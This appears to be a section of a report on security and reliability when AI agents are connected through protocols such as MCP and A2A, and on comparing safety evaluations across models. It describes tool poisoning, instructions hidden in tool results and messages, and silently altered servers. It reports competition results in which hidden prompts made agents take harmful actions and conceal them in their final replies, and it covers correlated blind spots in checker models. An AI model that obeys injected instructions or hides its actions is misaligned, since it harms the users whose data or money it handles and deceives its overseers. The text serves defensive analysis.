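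Developers of NLIP compared its speed with A2A's in a customer-support workflow with three agents. On two computers, coordination messages took 8.4 to 9.6 times as long with A2A's standard software as with NLIP, and on a third, faster computer they took about four times as long. Most of the gap came from opening connections. When the software reused connections, A2A took 2.75 times as long as NLIP on one machine and 1.27 times as long on a faster one.

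These timings leave out the model's own work, which usually takes far longer than sending a message, so a customer might not notice the difference. The test also did not count misunderstood bookings, leaked data or successful attacks. NLIP has three security profiles for different levels of risk, but this comparison does not show whether NLIP or A2A is safer.

### What the protocols leave open

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that standardising trust is much harder than standardising how a tool presents its capabilities, which is easy. The table applies this distinction to the two protocols in the kettle example.

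| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Message form | Tool lists, calls and results | Messages, tasks and results |
| Discovery | The server lists its tools on request | An agent card at a standard address, but no standard registry of agents |
| Continuity between messages | References that the server issues | Task and conversation numbers |
| Meaning | A description in ordinary language | Skill names, tags and examples |
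| Purpose of a request | Not checked | Not checked |
| Trustworthiness of content | Left to the application | Left to the two agents |
| Limits on authority | A token for one server, with stated permissions | Undefined for approvals given during a task |

The last row matters most when an agent acts with someone else's authority. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that the A2A specification deliberately does not define what an approval during a task covers, how long it lasts or how anyone can revoke it. When a shop employee approves the £6 charge, the protocol does not determine whether the courier may charge another £6 next week if the first attempt at collection fails. The two companies have to settle that in their contract and build the limit into their software.

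Developers also give agents written instructions in shared files. AGENTS.md is a common format for a project's rules, such as which changes need approval. An agent skill is a reusable package of instructions for a type of task, with a description of when to use it. The shop could write a skill for handling damaged goods and load it into agents from several suppliers.

Instruction files make procedures portable, but they do not enforce them. "Never refund more than £50" in such a file is a request to the model, and a different model may follow it less reliably. A £50 refund limit in the payment system holds whatever the model writes. A shop should also review a skill from a stranger as carefully as a program, because the agent may carry out the skill's instructions with all of the shop's permissions.

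### Servers with missing or faulty authentication

The first version of MCP did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone, and OAuth was only added to the specification in March 2025. Three studies from 2026 show that the results have been uneven. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Exposed by Design* (2026) both looked for servers on the internet, and the second also tested them for vulnerabilities. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the source code of servers in the public MCP registry, a catalogue from which users can install them.

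| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | Sent each server an opening MCP request and recorded how it authenticates clients | 40.55% had no authentication |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 internet-facing servers, July 2026 | Ran active security tests on each server | 91.8% had no OAuth |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 registry servers, August 2026 | Searched the code for 31 risky patterns | 9.57% flagged for unauthenticated network access |

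The figures differ partly because they measure different things. A server that requires a fixed password or key has authentication but no OAuth. If Zhou and colleagues had counted such servers as *Exposed by Design* did, their figure would have been 69.55%. The registry also contains many programs that run on the user's computer and need not be open to the network. Kraishan checked a sample of the scanner's warnings by hand and found that 30 of 42 about network access were correct, which lowers the 9.57% to about 6.8%.

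Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one server, meant for a company's internal use, let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

OAuth is the usual defence, but many developers implement it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. They tested only servers that allowed dynamic client registration and left out 316 behind strict company access controls, which may well be more secure. Still, flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the sample, which supports the project's decision to phase it out. The tests came before the July release, so they do not show whether the replacement works better.

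A company could also scan servers before installing them, which Kraishan's results suggest is useful but takes a lot of human checking. In a hand-checked sample, 56% of the warnings were correct. Only 17% of the warnings about unsafe handling of commands were correct, because a scanner that looks for patterns cannot easily tell how a program will use a piece of text. The scanner missed less, as only 2 of 120 files without a warning contained a real problem. Popularity was a poor substitute for checking, since servers with more stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, were only slightly less likely to have serious warnings.

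### Instructions hidden in descriptions and data

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of tokens, and it can mistake one for the other. An attacker can exploit this by placing instructions in a tool's description, an attack that security researchers call tool poisoning. The instructions can also arrive in a tool's result, for example in a calendar entry that an outsider wrote. An agent card can carry them too, because its descriptions may end up in the model's context.

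The damage an attack can do depends on what the agent can access. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) considers poisoned tools that read sensitive files, record the use of other tools, create phishing links or run code remotely. A successful attack does little damage if the agent can only read available collection times.

*Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) lists several defences that work at different stages: VIGIL checks an action before it takes effect, ShieldMCP inspects calls and responses, and MCPFixGen reverses abnormal actions afterwards. The first two can, in principle, stop a harmful refund before the money is sent. Reversal works better for a calendar entry than for a leaked address, because the disclosure can't be undone.

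Establishing how well such defences work is harder. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* examines how a fully reproducible test can still report an outcome that its own labels partly define. If a test counts every call to a tool marked "malicious" as a successful attack, a defence that blocks those calls will score very well, even if the calls would have done no harm. A better test would record the final outcome, such as whether customer data left the shop, and how many ordinary tasks the agent could still complete with the defence on.

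The surveys of servers do not fill this gap. Kraishan's scanner looks for hidden instructions in tool descriptions, but its accuracy at finding them is unknown because the hand-checked warnings covered only its seven other categories. Having a person approve tool calls helps if the screen shows the actual inputs, though someone who approves dozens of calls a day may stop reading them. Until better measurements exist, it is safest to assume that some hidden instructions will get through and to give the agent few permissions that an attacker could use.

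### Tools altered after approval

A tool that was safe when approved may change the next day. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification allows a server's list of tools to change. Servers that support change notices should send them to clients that have asked for them, but a dishonest operator can withhold them.

Kraishan compared successive registry entries for 8,900 servers with more than one published version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address at least once, and 40.6% had done so silently, keeping the same identifiers while their meaning or destination changed. Most silent changes may be harmless, since even a clearer description counts as one. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name deserve more attention. A company might have switched cloud provider, or somebody else might have taken over the server.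 In either case, the protocol does not alert users who have already installed the server.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity warning from the scanner. This does not show that the changes caused the problems, because larger and older projects had more warnings and more opportunity to change.

These figures probably miss many changes, because the registry does not record versions of the tools themselves. A server could change a tool that reads the calendar into one that deletes events, and its registry entry would stay the same.

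The main defence is pinning. When the shop approves a tool, the client stores a fingerprint of its name, description and input format, and it asks for approval again if any of them changes. Kraishan recommends pinning but did not measure how many attacks it would stop. Reviewing the changes could take considerable work. If tool definitions change about as often as registry entries do, a company that uses twenty servers that each have several versions would have to review roughly ten of them at least once.

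Pinning also works better for local tools than for remote ones. A client can fingerprint the code of a program on the shop's own computer, but for a remote server it can check only the description. The operator can replace the code behind an unchanged description, much as a model provider can replace the weights behind an unchanged name. Occasionally repeating a few harmless test calls could reveal some accidental changes, but not changes hidden by a server that recognises the tests.

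### Delegated authority and the combination of protocols

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it holds legitimate authority and someone without that authority gets it to act on their behalf. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) document *Security Best Practices* covers this problem for MCP servers that connect a client to another service. A related fault is token passthrough, in which a server uses the caller's token with another service. That service then attributes the server's actions to the caller, which makes an investigation harder.

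MCP's main defence is the rule that each token works with only one server, so a stolen calendar token should be useless for issuing refunds. The rule depends on developers following it, and the code scan found servers that do not. In the hand-checked sample, 33 of the 42 warnings about token passthrough were correct. The rule also does not stop an agent with a valid calendar token from misusing the calendar.

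Connecting two protocols can give an outsider access that neither would give alone. The courier's agent has no token for the shop's customer records, but the shop's agent may have one, and it reads the courier's messages. One of those messages could lead it to look up other customers' addresses and include them in its reply. The records server would receive a valid token and the courier's server would receive a normal A2A message, so each connection would work as designed even though the courier received data that the shop never meant to share.

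The surveys of MCP servers examined servers one at a time, so they give no rate for this kind of failure. Such failures are an example of the broader principle in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) that every capability developers add to an agent also gives attackers something to use.

One defence is to tie permissions to the task instead of the agent. In the kettle example, the agent would have access to one customer's address and one collection slot, only until the booking was finished. AGNTCY recommends this approach, though its article also promotes its own identity service for A2A. The shop could get much of the same protection from a fixed rule in its software that allows only the current customer's address in messages to the courier. The rule works even if the model misunderstands the request, but it can fail if an address appears in a field the programmer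 overlooked, so it needs testing too.

Detecting the problem afterwards requires records from both protocols, but Ghumare notes that developers usually monitor the A2A and MCP parts of a request separately. The July version of MCP standardises the labels that let monitoring software follow one request through several systems. This should help an investigator connect the courier's message with the customer lookup that followed.

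### One common protocol or many private connections

A company that writes separate code to connect each agent to each tool needs many small programs, and few of them will get a thorough security review. Connecting 20 agents to 50 tools this way could take 1,000 programs, while a common protocol would need only 70 implementations, one for each agent and each tool. Specialists from many companies can also examine the shared parts, and when researchers find a fault in the protocol's design, one revision can correct it for everyone who upgrades.

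The same concentration makes the protocol an attractive target. The project's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of the July release, Model Context Protocol (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that downloads have grown fourfold this year. Automated systems probably account for many of these downloads, so the total does not show how many people use MCP. But a serious fault in one of the kits could affect very many products at once.

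A shared protocol can reduce the average number of flawed connections while making it more likely that all of them are flawed at once. Suppose each of 1,000 private connections has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, independently of the others. On average, 50 will have one, and it is practically impossible that all 1,000 will. If they instead share a protocol that has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the average falls to 10, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 are vulnerable at the same time. These probabilities are invented, and the real averages would be closer together because developers also make mistakes when they implement a well-designed protocol.

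Dynamic client registration led to similar flaws in nearly all of the 119 MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, so an attacker who understood the flaw in one server could have looked for it in others. But outsiders were also able to find the pattern because the protocol was public and the servers worked alike, and the MCP project has since begun to phase the feature out. The high rate of flaws in MCP servers does not show that private code is safer, because nobody can carry out a comparable survey of private connections.

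On balance, a common protocol is better for message formats and login procedures, where mistakes are easy to make and expert review helps most. Decisions about what an agent may do are better kept in each company's own systems. If a shop's payment software refuses refunds above £50, an attacker who finds a flaw in MCP still has to get past that limit, because the protocol does not control it.

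## Shared errors when models from several developers work together

Common interfaces allow a company to combine models from different developers. A shop, for example, could use one developer's model to answer customers and another's to check each refund before the money goes out. This oversight is attractive because a model can check thousands of refunds a day at little cost, but it works only if the second model detects the first one's mistakes. Models from different developers often fail on the same cases, so a checker that finds 90% of all faults may find fewer than half of those that another model has missed.

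### Failures that a test of one model cannot reveal

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which groups of AI agents fail.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | The shop's agent and the courier's agent each wait for the other to confirm a collection time |
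| Conflict | Agents with opposing goals do harm in pursuing them | The two agents argue over who pays for the broken kettle while the customer waits |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate against other people's interests | The pricing agents of two rival shops settle on the same high price |

They also list seven risk factors: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems with commitment and trust, emergent agency (goal-directed behaviour that belongs to the group rather than to any member), and security weaknesses between agents.

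A group of agents can cause harm even if every member follows its own rules. Suppose a customer's £50 kettle arrives broken. The shop's agent may refund up to £50, and the courier's agent may pay up to £50 for damage in transit. If both approve the claim, the customer gets £100. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluators cannot predict such effects from tests of single agents.

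Shared protocols can reduce miscoordination. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents, argues that they do less to reduce conflict and collusion, because these arise when a harmful action serves an agent's goals. For example, two pricing agents can still fix prices even if they understand each other perfectly.

Experiments on groups of models from different developers have had uneven results. In *Mixture-of-Models* (2026), several models proposed answers and scored one another's. The group did better than the individual models in four of six categories of DarkBench, a test for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, but its replies sometimes included remarks from the internal discussion, such as explanations of why a rival answer was wrong. In a mathematics test, Qwen3-8B failed to deliver 11.2% of its proposals even after retries, while Gemma-3-12B delivered all of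 its proposals. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) studied debates with one malicious participant and cautions against treating mixed groups as always unsafe or always beneficial.

Some failures have little to do with who made the models. Cemri and colleagues, cited in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), studied more than 1,600 recorded runs in seven agent frameworks. They found 14 types of failure, including poor division of tasks and missing checks on results, and concluded that better models alone would not eliminate all of them.

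### What a second checker adds

Suppose two models each miss 10% of faulty refunds. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. In general, if each misses a share p of faults, the share that both miss is

p² + φp(1 − p),

where φ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the covariance, which is φ times the variance p(1 − p) of each checker's results. A φ of 0 means that one model's miss tells nothing about the other's, and a φ of 1 means that they miss exactly the same faults.

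| Correlation φ | Faults that both miss (%) | First model's misses that the second catches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 72 |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 36 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second model still reduces the share of faults missed from 10% to 6.4%. But a shop that assumed the models' errors were independent would expect 100 missed faults in 10,000 and get 640.

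For checkers with different miss rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one model misses 10% of faults and there are two candidates for a second model to check the same work. Candidate A misses 5% of faults, and its misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the first model's. Candidate B misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.4. With A, 4.4% of faults would get past both models, compared with 4.6% with B, so a second model's greater accuracy can outweigh its more strongly correlated errors.

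### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both got wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer (%) | Expected from random wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60 | 33 |
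| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3 | 12.7 |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face. Accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. The random baseline is probably too low, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The 60% figure reflects whether two models choose the same wrong answer, while φ measures how often they fail on the same question, so the 60% is not a value of φ.

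Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA, which compares the agreement between two models with what their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the models choose the same option if each picks according to its own probabilities. For example, two independent models that are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 52% of them. If they actually agree on 76%, then κ = (0.76 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.5. κ is 0 when the models agree only as often as independent models would, and 1 when they always agree.

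Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but Ross, So and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), where they gave seven newer models 64 trading decisions. Pairs of more capable models deviated from the sensible trade in more similar ways, while having the same provider made no clear difference. Seven models give only 21 overlapping pairs, so this is weaker evidence than the two large surveys.

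Similarity also biases models that judge other models' answers. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because good models resemble good judges. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was nevertheless the more accurate of the two on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

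Choosing a judge model from another company does not remove the bias in its ratings. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same one. Judges also underrate stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes mark as wrong.

### Shared weaknesses or hard questions

Two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) tested this explanation on the same two leaderboards. It estimated each question's difficulty and each model's ability, then measured the correlation between models' errors that these did not explain. This remaining correlation was much smaller than the correlation in the two 2025 studies, and for some pairs it was slightly negative.

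The adjustment can also hide real similarity. The researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a weakness that all the models share looks like a hard question. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when analysed alone, but similarities appeared once the researchers added models from other companies. On HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or the sample was too uniform to show otherwise. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had built them than to what they were good at, which suggests that some shared weaknesses are real.

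Measuring difficulty by how much people disagree on a question avoids this problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each answered by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions with similar levels of human disagreement, the correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty for humans explains little of it. However, some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings, because the correct answer was defined as the one most people chose.

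The cause of the correlation does not change the two-checker calculation. If both models miss a faulty refund because it is hard to spot, the money still leaves the account. The cause matters when the shop chooses a remedy. A model from a different developer may help with a weakness that comes from one company's training, but a case that is hard for every current model needs a person or a fixed rule.

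### Why larger panels add little

If two checkers share many errors, a company might try nine. Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth with

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ),

where n is the number of models and φ is their average correlation. For nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. However many models the panel had, it could not exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On three sets of questions of this general kind, the panel was at best 0.2 points more accurate than its best member.

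Panels can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product descriptions for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but did better than any single judge. By contrast, in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), where small models made rough estimates of quantities, none of 4,928 mixed teams did significantly better than the best single-model team.

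Average correlation can also understate how often every model fails at once. Suppose questions come in four equally common types, and each of three models fails on two types. If the first model fails on types 1 and 2, the second on 1 and 3, and the third on 1 and 4, all three fail on type 1, which is a quarter of all questions. If the third model instead fails on types 2 and 3, the three never all fail on the same question. In both cases, each model fails half the time and the correlation between any two models' failures is zero.

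Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All the models answered 17 of the problems (5.2%) wrong, so no system that picks one of their answers could get those problems right. A calculation from pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on about 2%. With only 17 cases, the true rate of shared failure could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

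Mixing families usually lowers the correlation, though often not by much.

| Study and task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE*, product data | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

In the last row, Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. The correlation fell by 0.10, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates made more difference than their families.

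Another reason brand names are a poor guide is that the correlation depends on the task. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair in Kohli's test, at 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 other tasks, found a correlation of only 0.12 between them, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. On forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

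The shop should therefore measure joint misses on its own cases. It could plant 300 faulty refunds among genuine ones and count how many get past both models. If 12 do, the estimated joint miss rate is 4%, with an uncertainty range of about 2% to 7%. Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The shop puts two opposite claims to each model separately, such as "this refund is within the rules" and "this refund breaks the rules". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

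### Attacks that work on several models

Correlated errors matter more when somebody is looking for the shared weakness. The security company Gray Swan ran a large public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI (the US government's AI testing centre) and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to control 13 models through instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

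The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that had worked on the most resistant model succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, although there were only 44 such attacks. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 but succeeded 25% to 64% of the time against other vulnerable models.

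A second model that is much more resistant than the first therefore gives good protection against many attacks, but less against an attacker skilled enough to defeat the stronger model. The competition tested models as agents, not as checkers of other agents, so these rates do not apply directly to checking. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have made the models look more alike. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

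The shop can make it less likely that both models fail by limiting what the checker reads. If both models read the customer's email, one instruction hidden in it could mislead both. A checker that sees only the order record and the proposed refund doesn't receive that instruction unless the first model copies it into the proposal.

### More choice, but perhaps the same few models

Common interfaces make it cheaper for a company to add a second supplier, but they also make it cheaper for every company to move to whichever model currently scores best. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites estimates that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business language model APIs by late 2025. Common interfaces may not have caused this concentration, since the cost of training large models also keeps the number of suppliers low.

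A company cannot see this risk by examining its own systems. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) explains that a fault in a widely used model affects all its customers at once, and that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified dependence on such models as a possible risk to the financial system.

Ross and colleagues express the same problem mathematically. Suppose N traders each deviate from the sensible trade with variance σ², and their deviations have an average correlation ρ. The variance of the average deviation is then

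(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. For the seven models tested, the variance could not fall below 0.010, about half the variance of a single model (0.021).

The same study also simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside random traders. With accurate information, more AI traders brought the price closer to the asset's true value. When all the AI traders received the same false commentary, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The commentary included a planted instruction to trade on a lower estimate, so part of the effect came from the AI traders obeying it. Each market also had only one AI model, so the experiment shows what happens when everyone chooses the same supplier, but not how much mixing suppliers would help.

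Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of these may have been unsuitable for the job. Using the same model everywhere can also have benefits. In another simulation, employers hired the best applicants when they all used the latest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their similarity. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a single shared algorithm makes it more likely that some people are rejected everywhere.

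Common interfaces probably reduce the risk from a fault that affects one supplier, such as an outage or a bad update, because customers can switch. They help much less with an error that most models share. Even in an outage, a customer benefits only if it has already tested the backup model on its own cases. If most other companies have chosen the same backup, its provider may not have enough capacity when they all switch at once.

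## Running the same safety test on different AI systems

Before the shop relies on a backup model, it should give both models the same safety test and compare the scores. Using the same questions doesn't by itself make the scores comparable, because the software that asks the questions, runs the model and marks the answers can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models.

### The parts of an evaluation

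Suppose a safety test consists of 300 harmful requests, such as a stranger asking for a customer's home address. Evaluators usually run such a test with an evaluation harness, which keeps only some parts of the evaluation fixed.

| Part | What can differ | What a harness fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Which requests, and in which version | The items, if everyone uses the same version of the test |
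| Prompt format | Instructions, worked examples, order of answer options | The wording, but not always the chat template |
| Tools and scaffold | Which tools the model can call, and for how many steps | Only where the harness supplies the agent, as Inspect can |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limit, amount of reasoning | The settings it requests, which a provider may ignore |
| Serving stack | Engine, precision, hardware, filters | Usually nothing |
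| Scorer | Text matching, a person or an AI judge | The scoring code and the judge's instructions |
| Result file | Only an average, or every answer | One format for each harness |

Three widely used harnesses are Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lm-evaluation-harness from the research group EleutherAI, and HELM from Stanford University. Each can run one test on many models, but two harnesses may implement the same benchmark differently. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early open-weight model that was reported to score both 63.7% and 48.8% on the knowledge test MMLU. One harness checked which answer letter the model produced, while the other compared the probabilities of the complete answers.

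Two scores with the same name may use different units. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on a standard text if the evaluator averages over tokens and 8.79 if they average over words, although the model's predictions are identical.

Batzner and colleagues propose a shared file format for results, called Every Eval Ever. Each record includes who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores, with their units and whether higher or lower is better. It can also include every individual answer. Converters translate the output of all three harnesses into this format. By May 2026, the project's public database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

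A common format cannot supply information that evaluators never recorded. The database draws on 31 kinds of source, and on average only 23% of the records from each kind give the temperature. Across all records, 98% do not identify the platform that ran the model. This gap is serious because the engine alone can change a score, as Pape and colleagues found.

The individual answers are the most useful for checking someone else's work. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM tests on three models and compared the new answers with the official ones. On one reasoning test, the Pythia models' official answers were empty and had scored zero, while the new run produced real text. In a refusal test, empty answers could make a model look safer than it is, just as rejected tool calls can.

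### How three institutes scored one model

Government testers ran into these problems the first time they worked together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. They used two harnesses, Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The tests included the GSM8K mathematics problems and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text.

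| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1, %) | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, reasoning before the answer |

All three institutes had given the model eight worked examples for GSM8K, and the US and Singapore had used the same eight. To explain the gap, they shared their code and read one another's transcripts. They found that their software extracted the final answer differently and set different limits on the length of the reasoning. After they aligned these details, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points.

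On SQuAD 2.0, the US team's score was 9.4 points higher than the UK's for the same model because the US team had spent more time improving its prompt. Debugging could not remove this gap, since it came from a deliberate choice. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things, namely how the model performs with a simple instruction (UK) and what it can do with a good one (US).

### Identical settings or tailored ones

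Testing every model with identical settings can understate the ability of a model that needs its own format. CAISI, the US testing centre, ran the mathematics tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) with an answer format supplied by the model's Chinese developer. Without that format, scores were 5 to 10% lower.

The best scaffold can also differ between models from the same company. Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds, Claude Code and CORE-Agent, with Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. One model was substantially more accurate with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, while the other was less accurate. Testing both models with the same scaffold would therefore have favoured one of them.

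Tailoring the settings to each model avoids this, but then the score partly measures the evaluator's effort. A developer that spends weeks improving the prompt for its own model and tests a rival's model with default settings could report a lead that disappears when somebody else repeats the test.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the institutes' network is now called. It recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, with the same criteria and judge. Whether they should also generate the answers in the same way depends on the question. They need to keep the other settings fixed when comparing prompts, but may need a different prompt for each model to find out what it is capable of.

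The guidance also recommends tuning prompts on different test items from those used for the final score, because evaluators might otherwise choose a prompt that happens to suit the scored questions. They would explore with two to five items, tune on roughly 70 to 80% of the set and score on the remaining 20 to 30%.

The guidance mainly covers capability and excludes refusal tests. For a refusal test, tailoring can mean finding the jailbreak that works best on each model, as a determined attacker would. CAISI did this by trying the same 30 public jailbreaks on every model and reporting the most effective one for each. In its tests of whether hidden instructions could take over an agent, it used a separate set of cases to choose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model.

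This is probably the best answer to the dilemma, because every model faces the same search even though the final prompts differ. It is still biased, because people write most public jailbreaks for well-known models. A less familiar model may resist the whole list but be vulnerable to an unpublished attack.

### How large a difference has to be

Suppose the shop's two candidates refuse 62% and 58% of the 300 harmful requests. If these were independent samples, the standard error of the gap would be

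√(0.62 × 0.38 / 300 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 300) ≈ 0.040,

or 4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about −4 to 12 points. The second model could therefore be the safer one. To bring the margin down from 8 points to 4, the shop would need about 1,150 requests for each model.

The shop can do better at no extra cost because both models answered the same requests. If both refuse a request, or both answer it, that request contributes nothing to the gap. Only the requests on which they differ matter. Let b be the number that only the first model refuses and c the number that only the second refuses. With n requests in total, the standard error is

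√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The first model refused 186 requests and the second refused 174. The difference is always 12, but its uncertainty depends on how often the models disagree on individual requests.

| Refused only by the first model | Refused only by the second model | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 66 | 4.0 | −3.8 to 11.8 |
| 30 | 18 | 2.3 | −0.5 to 8.5 |
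| 18 | 6 | 1.6 | 0.8 to 7.2 |

The first row assumes that the models fail independently. Real models tend to fail on the same cases, so the lower rows are more realistic. In the last row, the first model is probably safer on requests of this kind. The shop can only do this calculation if it has kept every answer. With only two published averages, it would be left with the widest interval.

If the shop split the test, tuning its prompts on three quarters of the requests and keeping the other 75 for the final score, the standard error for independent samples would double to 8 points. In its guidance, the network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and with a test this small the shop would do better to write new requests for the tuning.

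Scores for individual categories are also less certain than total scores. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025), which presents a commercial testing tool, tested 20 models on 250 prompts across ten kinds of risk. The best model scored 86.2% and the worst 52.4%, a gap far too large to be due to chance. But each category had only 25 prompts, so a score of 50% in one category has a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 70%.

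More elaborate methods can separate the difficulty of test items from the ability of the model. NIST's report AI 800-3 applies such a method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks and finds that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

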